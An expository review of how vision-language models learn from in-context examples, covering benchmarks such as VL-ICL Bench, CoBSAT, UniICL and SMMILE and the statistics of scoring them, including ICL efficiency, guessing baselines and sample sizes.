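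The choice of demonstrations can matter more than their number. Huang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a newer model, with random demonstrations and with ones that a retrieval system picked for their similarity to the query. The model scored 54.1% on OK-VQA with no demonstrations. The other scores are for 32 demonstrations.

| Source of the 32 demonstrations | Chosen at random | Chosen for similarity |
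|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA, the same dataset | 55.4% | 59.1% |
| TextVQA, the other dataset | 52.8% | 48.6% |

Similar examples from the same dataset helped, and similar examples from the other one did harm. Copying could explain both. In OK-VQA, a picture and question that closely resemble the query will often have the same answer, or a near variant. In TextVQA, the answer is usually whatever was written in that particular photograph, so copying it is a mistake. Huang and colleagues show individual cases in which models copied answers from demonstrations, but a handful of cases can't tell us how often it happened. (Earlier studies had also suggested that models follow the majority answer among their examples.)

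A late-2026 experiment on OpenFlamingo showed larger differences. *From Source Bias to Target Evidence* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used five datasets and four demonstrations, and scored answers by matching them with reference answers. On VizWiz, the model scored 8.4% with no demonstrations, 11.4% with demonstrations from a medical-image dataset, 20.0% with ones from VQAv2 and 37.0% with ones from VizWiz itself.

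Zhang and colleagues also tried demonstrations from the query's own dataset, replacing the correct answers with ones the model had generated. Across the five datasets, the average was 13.5% with no demonstrations, 25.5% with correct examples from other datasets and 34.4% with the model's own unchecked answers. Correct answers can't be the main reason for the gain if unchecked answers to questions from the query's own dataset work better. This fits format learning well, but the questions in these demonstrations also matched the query more closely, and there was no second scoring to show how many answers were right in substance. OpenFlamingo is also an old model whose scores are unusually sensitive to format.

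### Adding written reasoning

A demonstration that gives only "bike" as the answer to a question about a rack on a bus doesn't show how to reach the answer. Huang and colleagues therefore added a written explanation to each demonstration. They tested Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Llama-3.2 in sizes from 3 to 72 billion parameters, versions that other developers had trained to reason in writing, and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The ordinary models saw only answers in the main comparison. Each reasoning model first wrote an explanation for every demonstration, so that the examples would have the same format as its reply.

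The format of the demonstrations affected the score. LLaVA-CoT, a reasoning version of Llama-3.2, scored 42.3% on the reasoning benchmark M³CoT after eight demonstrations with bare answers, and 51.0% when the demonstrations included written explanations. Huang and colleagues suggest that bare answers can lead a reasoning model to neglect its own explanation. Learning the format can therefore also lower a score. Even the better result was below the 56.3% that LLaVA-CoT reached with no demonstrations.

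On three benchmarks of multi-step reasoning, GPT-4o mini judged the answers, which should remove most of the effect of wording. In 21 comparisons with written explanations, the reasoning models, including Gemini's reasoning mode, had a best few-shot score above their zero-shot score eight times, by at most 3.3 points. The ordinary models improved in seven of 21 comparisons, by less than two points. Even these gains overstate the benefit of the examples, because each few-shot score is the best of four attempts, with one, two, four and eight demonstrations.

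Better explanations changed most scores by only a point or two, in either direction. Huang and colleagues removed demonstrations for which the model had reached a wrong answer and, in other runs, gave the model correct human or reference explanations to reformat. The largest improvement, 7.3 points for a small InternVL model on M³CoT, still left the model below its zero-shot score.

Llama-3.2-11B's gains from demonstrations varied widely across benchmarks and scoring methods. Its score rose from 53.9% to 74.6% on TextVQA with two demonstrations, and from 20.1% to 44.0% on OK-VQA with eight. Both were scored by answer matching, with TextVQA using the dataset's own method. On the three benchmarks scored by a model judge, its best gain was 1.3 points. The benchmarks contain different questions, so these results don't isolate the effect of scoring, but a developer who saw only the first two would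 get a very different impression of the model.

Huang and colleagues found that vision-language models gained little from examples on these benchmarks, even when the examples included detailed explanations. They conclude that the models lack a real ability to learn from demonstrations, but their evidence doesn't establish this, because a score can rise or stay flat for reasons other than the ability to learn. If a question is clear and the difficulty is in seeing the picture or knowing a fact, even an excellent learner may gain nothing from four examples. InternVL2.5 had also trained on four of the five datasets, so it probably knew their formats already, and its zero-shot score on one of them was 98%. The study covers mostly open models and only one closed one.

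### Gains on newer models

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multimodal In-Context Learning via Inductive-Deductive Reasoning*, ran few-shot tests on more capable models. They retrieved the most similar cases from a separate part of each dataset and added up to three to the prompt. They found gains even when a closed model judged the replies against the reference answers.

| Model | Visual questions, 0 → 3 shots | School science questions (MDK12), 0 → 3 shots |
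|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8 → 88.5 | 57.5 → 64.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.8 → 85.8 | 64.4 → 71.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 85.3 → 89.6 | 62.2 → 66.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85.8 → 89.9 | 58.8 → 69.3 |

These results are evidence against the idea that models learn only the wording of answers from examples. But an example similar to the question can supply a fact, a method or the answer itself, particularly in school science, and Wang and colleagues report no run with random examples to measure how much this contributed. Examples can also show how specific an answer should be. If the reference answer is "dog" and the model replies "animal", even a lenient judge may reject it.

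The gains on visual questions are also small enough that details of the setup matter. Qwen3-VL-8B rises from 86.0% to 89.7% in one of the paper's tables and from 83.6% to 84.5% in another, on what appears to be the same test. Examples gave no consistent benefit on MMIQ, a set of visual logic puzzles. Gemini gained 3.9 points with three examples, while GPT-5.4 lost 1.7.

This also does not repeat the 2024 rescoring experiment. A repeat would require strict and tolerant scores for the same newer models, along with a zero-shot prompt that explains the format.

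### Measuring the gain that remains

A tester can run these checks on any question-answering or captioning benchmark. The tester first adds the dataset's conventions to the zero-shot prompt. For VizWiz, this could be: "Answer in one or two words. If the photograph does not contain the answer, reply 'unanswerable'." The few-shot prompt should include the same sentences, so that the two prompts differ only in the demonstrations. The tester then scores every reply twice, once strictly and once with tolerance for wording. The numbers below are invented to show how the comparison works.

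| Prompt | Strict score | Tolerant score |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations, format not stated | 30 | 42 |
| No demonstrations, format stated | 41 | 44 |
| Four demonstrations, format stated | 46 | 48 |

The usual comparison, between the top-left and bottom-left scores, shows a gain of 16 points. Stating the format, without any examples, accounts for 11 of them. Demonstrations add the other five points to the strict score and four points to the tolerant score, and only the four-point gain still needs an explanation.

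Both checks are worth doing because each can fail. OpenFlamingo sometimes gave answers of the wrong length despite an instruction to be brief, so stating the format doesn't guarantee a fair zero-shot score. A tolerant judge accepts different wording, but it still marks a model wrong for answering when the dataset's correct response is to decline. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which follows format instructions well, did slightly worse on TextVQA with demonstrations than without, even under strict matching.

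The judge needs testing as well. It should accept replies that match the reference exactly and reject ones the tester knows are wrong, and it shouldn't see how many demonstrations the model had. A person should grade a sample of the same replies. For captions, the rater's instructions should cover errors and omissions but not creativity, so that short captions don't lose marks for style. For VizWiz, separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions will show whether a model has improved on both or just declines more often. If the tester retrieved the demonstrations for their similarity to the query, a run with random ones will show how much of the remaining gain depends on having a near match in the prompt.

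## Test tasks built so that the examples are needed

Because scores on question answering are hard to interpret, Zong and colleagues built VL-ICL Bench from tasks that a model is meant to learn from the examples. The model answers in text in six of the ten tasks and produces a picture in the other four.

### The six tasks with text answers

| Task | What each example shows | What the model has to infer | What else it has to do |
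|---|---|---|---|
| Naming (Fast Open MiniImageNet) | A photograph from one of two categories, with an invented name | Which name goes with which category | Recognize the category in a new photograph |
| Counting (CLEVR Count Induction) | A scene of simple objects, an attribute such as "color: red", and a number | That the answer is the number of matching objects | Pick out objects by shape, size, color or material, even when one partly covers another |
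| Operator induction | Two digits with a question mark between them, and the result | Whether the question mark means plus, minus or times | Read the digits and do the arithmetic |
| Interleaved operator induction | The same kind of sum, with each number in its own picture | The same | Combine two pictures for every sum |
| Boxed text (TextOCR) | A photograph with a red box around some text, and that text | That the answer is the text in the box | Read it exactly |
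| Matching (Fast Matching MiniImageNet) | Two photographs and an invented word | That the word marks whether both photographs show the same category | Compare the photographs |

Naming and matching use invented words, while the other four tasks use familiar operations. How much the model has to learn from the examples also depends on the instruction. Zong and colleagues wrote short and detailed versions of the instructions and used the detailed ones in their main runs. For boxed text, both versions state the whole rule. For operator induction, the instruction lists the three possible operators. For counting, the instruction is to find all the objects that fit the description and work out "what operation to use", so it omits only that the operation is counting.

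Models made different mistakes on different tasks, and only some of these were failures to work out the task. In naming, they often gave the ordinary name of the category instead of the invented one. In counting, when they had few or no examples, they tended to rephrase the question or remark that the object was present. With more examples they gave a number, but often the wrong one. On operator induction they frequently used the wrong operator, and on the interleaved version a model might answer "12" when the two pictures showed 1 and 2. On boxed text, they added nearby words or missed a letter.

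### Results for models from 2023 and 2024

The table covers five of the sixteen models in the main comparison. GPT-4V was OpenAI's closed model, and the other four are open. Each cell gives the score with no examples and the best score at any number of shots. The maximum was five shots for naming and matching and eight for the other tasks. If the two numbers are the same, examples never raised the score.

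| Task | GPT-4V | LLaVA-OneVision-72B | InternLM-XComposer2.5 | Phi-3-Vision | VILA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | 0 → 78.0 | 0 → 98.7 | 0 → 91.0 | 0 → 50.0 | 0 → 38.2 |
| Counting | 6.0 → 42.0 | 0.5 → 42.3 | 6.0 → 63.2 | 0 → 34.5 | 3.5 → 34.3 |
| Operator induction | 24.0 → 92.0 | 33.3 → 75.6 | 36.7 → 41.7 | 0 → 54.4 | 28.3 → 28.3 |
| Interleaved operators | 36.0 → 74.0 | 38.3 → 47.8 | 38.3 → 38.3 | 0 → 27.8 | 28.3 → 28.3 |
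| Boxed text | 39.3 → 50.0 | 48.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 42.5 | 8.0 → 41.5 | 28.0 → 30.2 |
| Matching | 0 → 58.2 | 0 → 70.3 | 0 → 46.8 | 0 → 50.8 | 0 → 49.9 |

Examples raise scores much more on these tasks than on question answering. GPT-4V's gain on operator induction is one of the clearest, since a model that always adds would get only about a third right. GPT-4V scored 66% with one example, 84% with two and 92% with four. One example usually shows which operator is meant, so the later examples must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making it clearer that the examples and the query share an operator.

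The zeros in the naming row are by design, because a model can't produce a name it has never seen. Once the examples show both names, picking one at random gives 50%. LLaVA-OneVision-72B's 98.7% is therefore strong evidence that it learned which name goes with which category, but Phi-3-Vision's 50% is no evidence of this. A model can also score 50% on matching without learning from the examples. LongVA, another open model, scored exactly 50.0% at every number of shots in all three runs, as it would by always giving the same word.

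Adding more examples often lowered scores. GPT-4V's counting score reached 42% with four examples and fell to 32% with eight. InternLM-XComposer2, an earlier version of the model in the table, scored about 40% on operator induction with one to four examples, 29% with eight, and zero with 16, 32 or 64. On the interleaved version, ten of the sixteen models did best with no examples. Zong and colleagues attribute these declines to the number of images and tokens, which can exceed what the models handled in training.

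A good zero-shot score was a poor predictor of how much a model would gain from examples. Averaged over the six tasks, Phi-3-Vision ranked second-worst without examples but third-best for ICL efficiency, which measures how far examples raise accuracy above the zero-shot level. VILA-7B ranked fifth-best without examples but fourth-worst for efficiency. This is partly because a model that starts at zero has more room to improve. Phi-3-Vision got nothing right on operator induction without examples, even though guessing one operator would have earned some credit. Its answers were probably in the wrong format, and if so, some of its gain came from learning the right one.

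Further training to follow instructions may also reduce how much a model benefits from examples. With eight examples, Qwen-VL scored 56.7% on operator induction, while Qwen-VL-Chat, the version with that extra training, scored 25.0%. On naming, Qwen-VL's best score was 79.5% and Qwen-VL-Chat's was 58.0%. But the chat version did slightly better on counting, and the two versions of another model, IDEFICS-9B, showed no consistent difference.

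Zong and colleagues also compared three sizes of LLaVA-OneVision. On naming, the models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters peaked at 41.3% and 49.5%, while the one with 72 billion peaked at 98.7%. They describe this as a threshold at which the ability emerges, but they tested no model between 7 and 72 billion, so the improvement could equally have been gradual.

### Made-up names and real names

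Zong and colleagues reran the naming task with the categories' ordinary names. GPT-4V then scored 48% with no examples and peaked at 90%, compared with a peak of 78% with invented names. Qwen-VL-Chat peaked at 88.3% instead of 58.0%, and IDEFICS-80B at 94.7% instead of 62.5%. With ordinary names, a model can recognize the object and use the examples only to see how the dataset refers to it. Much of the gain could therefore be format learning, an explanation that invented names rule out.

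Zong and colleagues conclude that the version with invented names is much harder, but three of the thirteen models they tested on both versions had a higher peak score with invented names. InternLM-XComposer2.5 scored 91.0% with invented names and 84.5% with real ones. Mantis, an open model trained on prompts with several pictures, scored 84.3% with invented names and 49.3% with real ones. This may be because a familiar object suggests several correct names and the scoring program accepts only one, while a model has no competing guess for what a "dax" is called.

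A model can fail on this task even when the prompt contains enough information. Qwen-VL-Chat scored 0.5% in the one-shot setting, but repeating the same material raised its score to 41.0% with two copies and 62.5% with three. The copies added nothing about what the names meant, but they may have made it clearer that the model was supposed to use the names. Repetition brought no consistent gain on operator induction or counting.

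### Reading the pictures and handling long prompts

To measure how much the pictures add to the difficulty, Zong and colleagues replaced them with text, such as the sum itself or a list of the objects in the scene. All scores below are for eight examples.

| Task | Qwen-VL-Chat, pictures → text | InternLM-XComposer2, pictures → text | LLaVA-Next-7B, pictures → text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator induction | 25.0 → 71.7 | 28.9 → 83.3 | 0 → 68.3 |
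| Interleaved operators | 5.6 → 66.7 | 4.4 → 78.3 | 5.0 → 70.0 |
| Counting | 30.2 → 53.5 | 22.8 → 41.0 | 0.2 → 36.5 |

All three models could evidently infer an operator from examples and apply it. A tester who had seen only the picture scores might have concluded that they couldn't. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from misread digits, because text also makes the prompt far shorter. (The later TwinICL benchmark is built around this kind of comparison.)

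Counting remained difficult even with the objects listed in words. InternLM-XComposer2 and LLaVA-Next also did worse on the text version with eight examples than with one, so images aren't the only cause of the decline with more examples.

Zong and colleagues tested the effect of prompt length with SelfExtend, which lets a model handle longer inputs without further training. They extended the context windows of LLaVA-Next and VILA-7B from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. On operator induction, LLaVA-Next's best score rose from 10.6% to 11.7%, and VILA's stayed at 28.3%. Scores on boxed text also barely changed. Naming improved more, from 37.2% to 51.0% for LLaVA-Next and from 38.2% to 54.0% for VILA, but the new scores were only about as good as choosing randomly between the two names.

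Some of the failures happened well within the original context window. LLaVA-Next scored 24.7% on boxed text with no examples and 0.8% with one, though the two pictures in the one-example prompt take up only about 1,200 tokens. The model was trained on single pictures, so adding a second may have been enough to cause the drop. InternLM-XComposer2 scored zero on operator induction with 16 examples, but it uses only 64 tokens per picture, so the examples and query should have fitted easily.

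Asking a model to analyze the examples before answering didn't reliably help. With one example, doing so raised Qwen-VL-Chat's score on boxed text from 17.2% to 28.5% but cut its counting score from 29.8% to 10.5%. Choosing examples that resembled the query raised the best scores by about three points on the tasks where Zong and colleagues tried it.

### Tasks with a picture as the answer

In the other four tasks, the model has to draw. One reverses the naming task, so the model sees an invented name and draws something from that category. In another, an invented word stands for a number. If "perpo" means two, the right response to "perpo dogs" is a picture of two dogs. A third uses invented words for attributes such as red.

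The fourth task is CoBSAT, from *Can MLLMs Perform Text-to-Image In-Context Learning?* (Zeng, Kang and colleagues, 2024). Each prompt states one part of the picture to be drawn and leaves another to be inferred from the examples. The word "red" might come with a picture of a red car and "blue" with a blue car. The model is then given only "pink" and should draw a pink car. In the reverse version, the text names the objects, and the pictures share a color that the text doesn't mention. CoBSAT has both versions for color, background, style, action and texture, for ten tasks in all. Each task has ten possible values for the unstated part, and a picture counts as correct only if both parts are right.

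Zeng and colleagues gave the SEED-LLaMA model two examples per prompt, and it drew the right picture 68% of the time when the text gave the color and the model had to infer the object from the examples. On most of the other tasks, it scored between about 16% and 35%. When the prompt had no examples but stated the full target, such as "red car" instead of "red", SEED-LLaMA got 73.0% of the color pictures right but only 26.4% of the action pictures. A low score on the action task is therefore weak evidence of whether the model understood the examples.

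They also replaced the pictures in the examples with text descriptions and had Google's Gemini describe the picture it would produce. With four examples and a hidden object, Gemini's score on the style task rose from 54.0% to 88.8%. But with two examples and a hidden color, its score fell from 55.5% to 15.0%.

When Zong and colleagues included CoBSAT in their benchmark, they scored the hidden and stated parts separately. These are the results with eight examples:

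| Model | Hidden part right | Stated part right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emu1-Gen | 82.0 | 17.0 | 9.7 |
| Emu2-Gen | 78.3 | 29.3 | 20.8 |
| GILL | 72.3 | 15.8 | 8.0 |
| SEED-LLaMA-14B | 57.2 | 80.8 | 43.8 |

Strangely, three of the models did much better on the part they had to infer than on the part they were told, possibly because they copied the examples. If every example shows something red, a model that redraws one of them gets the hidden color right but usually gets the stated object wrong. Emu2-Gen's score on the stated part fits this pattern, falling from 62.0% with no examples to 29.3% with eight. A tester who scored only the hidden part would mistake such copying for good inference.

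### Removing the instruction from familiar questions

A tester can also make examples necessary by stripping an ordinary question of the wording that identifies the task. *MIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this with counting and color questions from VQAv2. Its examples have labels like "rabbit: 3" instead of questions such as "How many people are in the room?", so the model has to work out that the number is a count.

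Because this design keeps the original question available, a tester can compare the two versions on the same kind of picture. The models in Liu and colleagues' few-shot tests did substantially better with the explicit question. Among the models that could use examples, IDEFICS improved markedly as the number of examples grew, and OpenFlamingo soon stopped improving. A third model, MMICL, didn't follow the answer format. Most of the open models that Liu and colleagues tried got worse with more examples, and the published few-shot results leave those models out.

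MIBench includes a task in which the examples show the possible labels for a picture. Removing the pictures from the examples lowered most models' scores, and the drop was larger when there were more examples. This suggests that the models had learned something from the pairing of pictures and labels. On questions from OK-VQA, however, removing the pictures made little difference to OpenFlamingo's scores, so in-context learning on familiar questions can depend mostly on the text.

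### Grouping tasks by what the examples contribute

*UniICL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups tasks by what the examples contribute, whereas VL-ICL Bench groups them by the abilities they require, such as perception or reasoning. The UniICL benchmark has 15 tasks at six levels, some with text answers and some with picture answers. The table gives two open models' scores on the text tasks with no examples and with the best number of examples up to eight. All scores run from 0 to 100, but they come from different measures.

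| Level | What the examples contribute | Qwen3-VL-32B | InternVL3.5-38B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which visual details to attend to | 79.7 → 80.1 | 48.4 → 50.0 |
| Imitation | A style or structure to reproduce | 83.8 → 85.1 | 77.9 → 79.2 |
| Conception | The meaning of a new word | 24.0 → 63.0 | 22.0 → 27.0 |
| Deduction | The earlier steps of a sequence | 82.0 (no comparison) | 77.0 (no comparison) |
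| Analogy | An unstated rule to apply elsewhere | 41.3 → 83.4 | 41.5 → 73.7 |
| Discernment | Standards for judging beauty or spotting fakes | 68.8 → 68.8 | 42.0 → 64.1 |

Qwen3-VL improved greatly on tasks where it needed the examples to learn a word or find a rule, and almost not at all on the others. A single average would hide this difference. Without examples, the two models scored nearly the same on Conception, but their best scores were 36 points apart, which makes the task useful for comparing them.

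Xu and colleagues checked their grouping of tasks into six levels by comparing how scores on different tasks changed as they added examples. The average correlation was 0.746 for tasks at the same level and 0.063 for tasks at different levels. This supports the grouping, but each level has only two or three tasks, and Xu and colleagues set the figure for Deduction to 1 because its examples are steps in a single sequence. The correlations also don't test whether the levels run from simple to advanced thinking, as intended.

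Xu and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions because a model can sometimes get the answer from the options without using the examples. They also found that replacing the examples with random ones changed the scores of ordinary vision-language models on the text tasks by 7.3% on average, while reversing the order of the examples changed them by 1.8%.

### Examples chosen by medical experts

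Medical few-shot tests have often used random examples, which may have nothing to do with the query. For *SMMILE*, Rabow, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead had nine doctors and two medical students write 111 problems, each with 2 to 19 examples designed to teach the task. The problems cover 13 kinds of image.

OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, going from 32.6% without examples to 49.9% with them when a language model judged the answers. Across the 15 models, examples added eight points on average. Clinicians who graded the same models found a smaller gain for GPT-4o, from 33.3% to 43.2%. They also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained five points with examples, while the judge's scores showed a one-point loss. Rabow and colleagues suspect that the judge gave too much credit to answers that copied the wording of the examples.

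Even with examples, seven of the models scored below 27.9%, the score from picking one of the example answers at random. Random picking scores this high because in 69 of the 111 problems, at least one example has the same answer as the query.

Rabow and colleagues used those 69 problems to test the effect of order. All nine models in this test did better when the last example had the matching answer, in one case by 71 points, and worse when the first example had it. The researchers describe this as a bias toward recent examples, but a model that often copies the last answer would produce the same pattern. Such copying may also explain why order mattered so much more here than in UniICL, where copying an example's answer may less often give the correct one.

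A multiple-choice version of the test took its options from the examples' answers. On this version, 11 of the 15 models did worse with the examples than without them. The options already show which answers are possible, so much of the examples' benefit in the open-ended version may have come from showing models the likely answers. A text-only model that saw no images scored 38.6% on the multiple-choice version without examples, which suggests that some problems can be solved without the picture.

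Adding one irrelevant example lowered the average score of nine models from 24.9% to about 22.6%, whether or not the example came from the same medical specialty. The drop is small given an uncertainty of about four points on most individual scores, and one model improved.

SMMILE ensures that the examples are relevant, but not that they are necessary. GPT-4o answered a third of the problems without them, presumably by using medical knowledge and the image in the question. To measure learning from the examples, a tester could drop the problems that strong models solve without them, or replace the diagnoses with invented names.

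### Which tasks still separate models

Two-category naming and operator induction are no longer good ways to compare strong models. In Zong and colleagues' tests, the best scores on these tasks were already 98.7% and 92%, and models have improved a lot since. Matching was too hard for some models. Six of the sixteen had best scores between 46% and 52%, about what a model would score by always giving the same word.

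In 2026 Xu and colleagues ran BAGEL, an open model with about 14 billion parameters, on VL-ICL Bench. They also ran UniICL, a version of BAGEL they had trained on about 767,000 few-shot prompts.

| Task | Best score in Zong and colleagues' tests | BAGEL | UniICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | 98.7 | 72.0 | 83.5 |
| Counting | 63.2 | 60.5 | 62.5 |
| Operator induction | 92.0 | 25.0 | 81.7 |
| Interleaved operators | 74.0 | 65.0 | 55.0 |
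| Boxed text | 51.7 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Matching | 70.3 | 56.2 | 57.2 |
| CoBSAT | 43.8 | 50.5 | 63.0 |

Counting, boxed text, matching and CoBSAT all leave room for improvement in this table, though the leading closed models of late 2026 may do much better than BAGEL. A task can leave room for improvement and still be a poor test of learning from examples. Boxed text depends mainly on reading, and CoBSAT partly on drawing. In drawing the right number of objects, BAGEL scored 70.0% without examples and 75.0% at its best, so examples added little.

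Training on few-shot prompts can also change the ranking. It more than tripled BAGEL's best score on operator induction, but BAGEL's score on the interleaved version fell. After Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen-VL on CoBSAT prompts, its score on the color task with two examples and a hidden object rose from 54.0% to 85.2%, even though the test used objects and colors that were not in the training set. When one model beats another on these tasks, testers should therefore check whether it was trained on similar prompts.

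Using five categories instead of two would make the naming task harder without changing its basic design. A random choice among the names would be right only 20% of the time, and the model would have to avoid confusing five new words.

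## Scores, guessing baselines and sample sizes

A few-shot test produces a curve of accuracy against the number of examples, and a benchmark has to reduce each curve to a few numbers before it can rank models. Zong and colleagues use zero-shot accuracy, peak accuracy (the best score at any number of shots, including zero) and ICL efficiency, which is the area between the curve and the zero-shot level as a share of the total possible area.

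### Working out ICL efficiency

Suppose a tester tries the shot counts $k_0 = 0, k_1, \ldots, k_m$. Let $g_i$ be the accuracy at $k_i$ shots minus the zero-shot accuracy, in percentage points. With straight lines between the points, the efficiency is

$$E = \frac{1}{100\,k_m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(k_i-k_{i-1})\,\frac{g_{i-1}+g_i}{2}.$$

This is the calculation for GPT-4V on operator induction:

| Shots | Accuracy | Gain over zero-shot | Area since the previous row |
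|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0 | |
| 1 | 66 | 42 | 21 |
| 2 | 84 | 60 | 51 |
| 4 | 92 | 68 | 128 |
| 8 | 92 | 68 | 272 |

The areas add up to 472 out of a possible 800 (8 shots times 100 points), so the efficiency is 59%, which matches the published figure. More than half of the area lies between four and eight shots, where GPT-4V didn't improve. The spacing of the shot counts also gives the four-shot score three times the weight of the one-shot score.

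A high zero-shot score limits efficiency, because the area below the starting level counts in the total but can't count as a gain. Zong and colleagues point out that the two scores can add up to at most 100%. GPT-4V started at 24%, so even a perfect score from the first example onward would have given it an efficiency of only about 71%. (The straight line from zero to one shot costs the other five points.)

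This can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. On operator induction, LLaVA-OneVision-72B was more accurate than Phi-3-Vision at every number of shots, but its efficiency was 29.8%, compared with 46.8% for Phi-3-Vision. Phi-3-Vision started at zero accuracy, so all of its later accuracy counted as improvement.

### Why peak accuracy favors noisy curves

Peak accuracy in these tests is the best of five scores, so a model whose scores vary more is more likely to get a high peak by chance. On the interleaved operator task, LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored between 36.7% and 42.8% with up to four examples and peaked at 47.8% with eight. Its three runs also varied most with eight examples, with a spread of 10 points compared with two or three at the other shot counts.

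The peak score also doesn't show when examples make a model worse. VILA-7B's published peak on operator induction is 28.3%, which it scored without examples, and it scored no more than 11.1% when given them.

Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, suggest comparing the best of several scores with the best of several guessers. Let $F(k)$ be the probability that one guesser gets at most $k$ of $n$ questions right. All of $t$ independent guessers do that badly with probability $F(k)^t$, so the best one has an average accuracy of

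$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n} k\left[F(k)^t - F(k-1)^t\right].$$

On 100 questions with two possible answers, a random guesser scores 50% on average, but the best of ten random guessers scores 57.5% on average. With 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 guessers for the best score to average 57.5%.

Yauney and Mimno tested six text-only models on 16 tasks, trying up to 200 sets of demonstrations for each and keeping the best score. The best score beat ordinary guessing in 255 of 288 cases. In 56 of those, it didn't beat the best score from a group of guessers as large as the number of demonstration sets tried.

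A tester can avoid the problem by fixing the number of shots in advance, or by choosing it on one set of queries and reporting the score on another. Alayrac and colleagues similarly used five of their 16 benchmarks to make design decisions for Flamingo and held back the other 11 until the design was finished. They warned that the scores on the five might be too high.

### Two made-up names and a 50% guess

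The zero-shot score is often the wrong baseline for measuring a gain. In the naming task it is always zero, and Zong and colleagues call the chance rate "effectively zero" because the model can write anything. But once the demonstrations have shown both made-up names, picking one of them at random scores about 50%.

LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 0, 13.5, 48.2, 49.5 and 49.5% at 0, 1, 2, 4 and 5 shots. By the formula above, its efficiency is about 37%, although its scores give no evidence that it connected either name with a picture. (This figure is a calculation from the published scores, not one that Zong and colleagues report. Their table for this model labels the last column as eight shots, but the scores for the larger model in the same table match its five-shot scores elsewhere.)

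The argument depends on what counts as a shot, because that determines when the model has seen both names. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues counted pictures per name, so one of their shots showed one picture of each category. Zong and colleagues don't specify how they count in either their description of the task or their instructions for running the code. But Qwen-VL-Chat reached 62.5% with a single shot repeated three times, which would be hard if the prompt contained only one of the names. Their benchmark therefore probably counts pictures per name too, so five shots would mean ten pictures. In operator induction, a shot is a single sum.

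If a model has seen both names after one shot and picks at random from then on, its efficiency is 45%. A model that always gives the same word in the matching task gets the same result. Compare the published figures:

| Task | Model | Peak accuracy | ICL efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | Random picking | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| Naming | OpenFlamingo-9B | 58.2 | 46.2 |
| Naming | GPT-4V | 78.0 | 41.8 |
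| Matching | Always the same word | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| Matching | LongVA | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| Matching | GPT-4V | 58.2 | 38.3 |

LongVA's constant 50% gives it the second-highest efficiency of the sixteen models on matching. GPT-4V scores below random picking on both tasks because it needed more than one shot to start using the made-up words.

Accuracy can be corrected for guessing by computing $(a-g)/(100-g)$, where $a$ is the accuracy and $g$ is the accuracy expected from guessing, both in percent. With this correction, LLaVA-OneVision-72B scores 97% at five shots on the naming task, GPT-4V scores 56%, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B scores just below zero.

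A model can score near 50% without guessing. For example, it might write "dog" in half of its replies and the right made-up name in the other half, which would mean that it learned the names but didn't always use them. To distinguish this from guessing, a tester can report how many replies contained one of the two made-up names, and how many of those were correct.

### Always adding

Operator induction has a guessing strategy that works without any examples. A model can read the two digits and always add them. With digits from 0 to 9 and three operators, there are 300 possible sums. Always adding gets the following right:

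| True operator | Cases | Correct | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | 100 | 100 | The guess is the rule |
| Minus | 100 | 10 | Adding zero and subtracting zero give the same result |
| Times | 100 | 2 | 0 and 0, 2 and 2 |

That makes 112 of 300, or 37.3%. Always subtracting gets 37.0%, and always multiplying gets 34.3%. These figures, too, are calculated from the task's design and don't appear in the paper. The benchmark uses 20 pairs of digits with each operator, or 60 queries, so the exact figure depends on how many of those pairs contain a zero.

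Several models' zero-shot scores are close to this. On the ordinary version, LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 33.3%, and IDEFICS2 and InternLM-XComposer2.5 both scored 36.7%. On the interleaved version, those three and LLaVA-OneVision-7B all scored 38.3% (23 of 60). Four models are unlikely to get the same score in different ways, so the simplest explanation is that they all read the digits correctly and defaulted to one operator. Confirming this would require checking their replies.

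So a zero-shot score of 38% here doesn't mean that a model can do over a third of the task. The few-shot scores also look less impressive when compared with random guessing. A model that picked an operator at random for each query would average about 36%. The best of its five scores would average about 43%, or 40% if each score were an average of three runs. InternLM-XComposer2.5's published peak of 41.7% falls between those last two figures, while GPT-4V's 92% is far above them.

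Guessing levels matter for older benchmarks as well. In HatefulMemes, a model judges whether a picture with a caption is hateful, and guessing scores 50 on the usual measure. *OpenFlamingo* (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023) reports 51.6 for its largest model without examples and 53.8 with 32. The largest Flamingo model went from 46.4 to 70.0, so the first 3.6 points of its gain only brought it up to the guessing level.

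### How many queries a test needs

Even if a model's ability stays the same, its score will vary with the queries that happen to be in the test. For a true accuracy of $p$ and $n$ independent queries, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error of an accuracy score is about 6 points with 60 queries and an accuracy near 30%. Near 50%, it is 3.5 points with 200 queries and 2.5 points with the 400 queries in the matching task. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true value, so a score of 30% on the operator task is compatible with a true value anywhere from 18% to 42%. Reducing the standard error to 2 points near 50% would take 625 queries.

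GPT-4V's operator scores are all even percentages, which suggests that it was tested on only 50 queries. If so, its rise from 84% to 92% between two and four examples amounts to four more correct answers and could easily be luck, but the rise from 24% to 92% is too large to be luck.

The plus-or-minus figures in the benchmark's tables show how much the score varied over three runs on the same queries, so they don't include the error from sampling so few queries. For most models, the zero-shot figure is ±0.00, because the runs had no demonstrations to vary and the model always chose its most likely next word. The uncertainty from having only 60 queries is still about 6 points.

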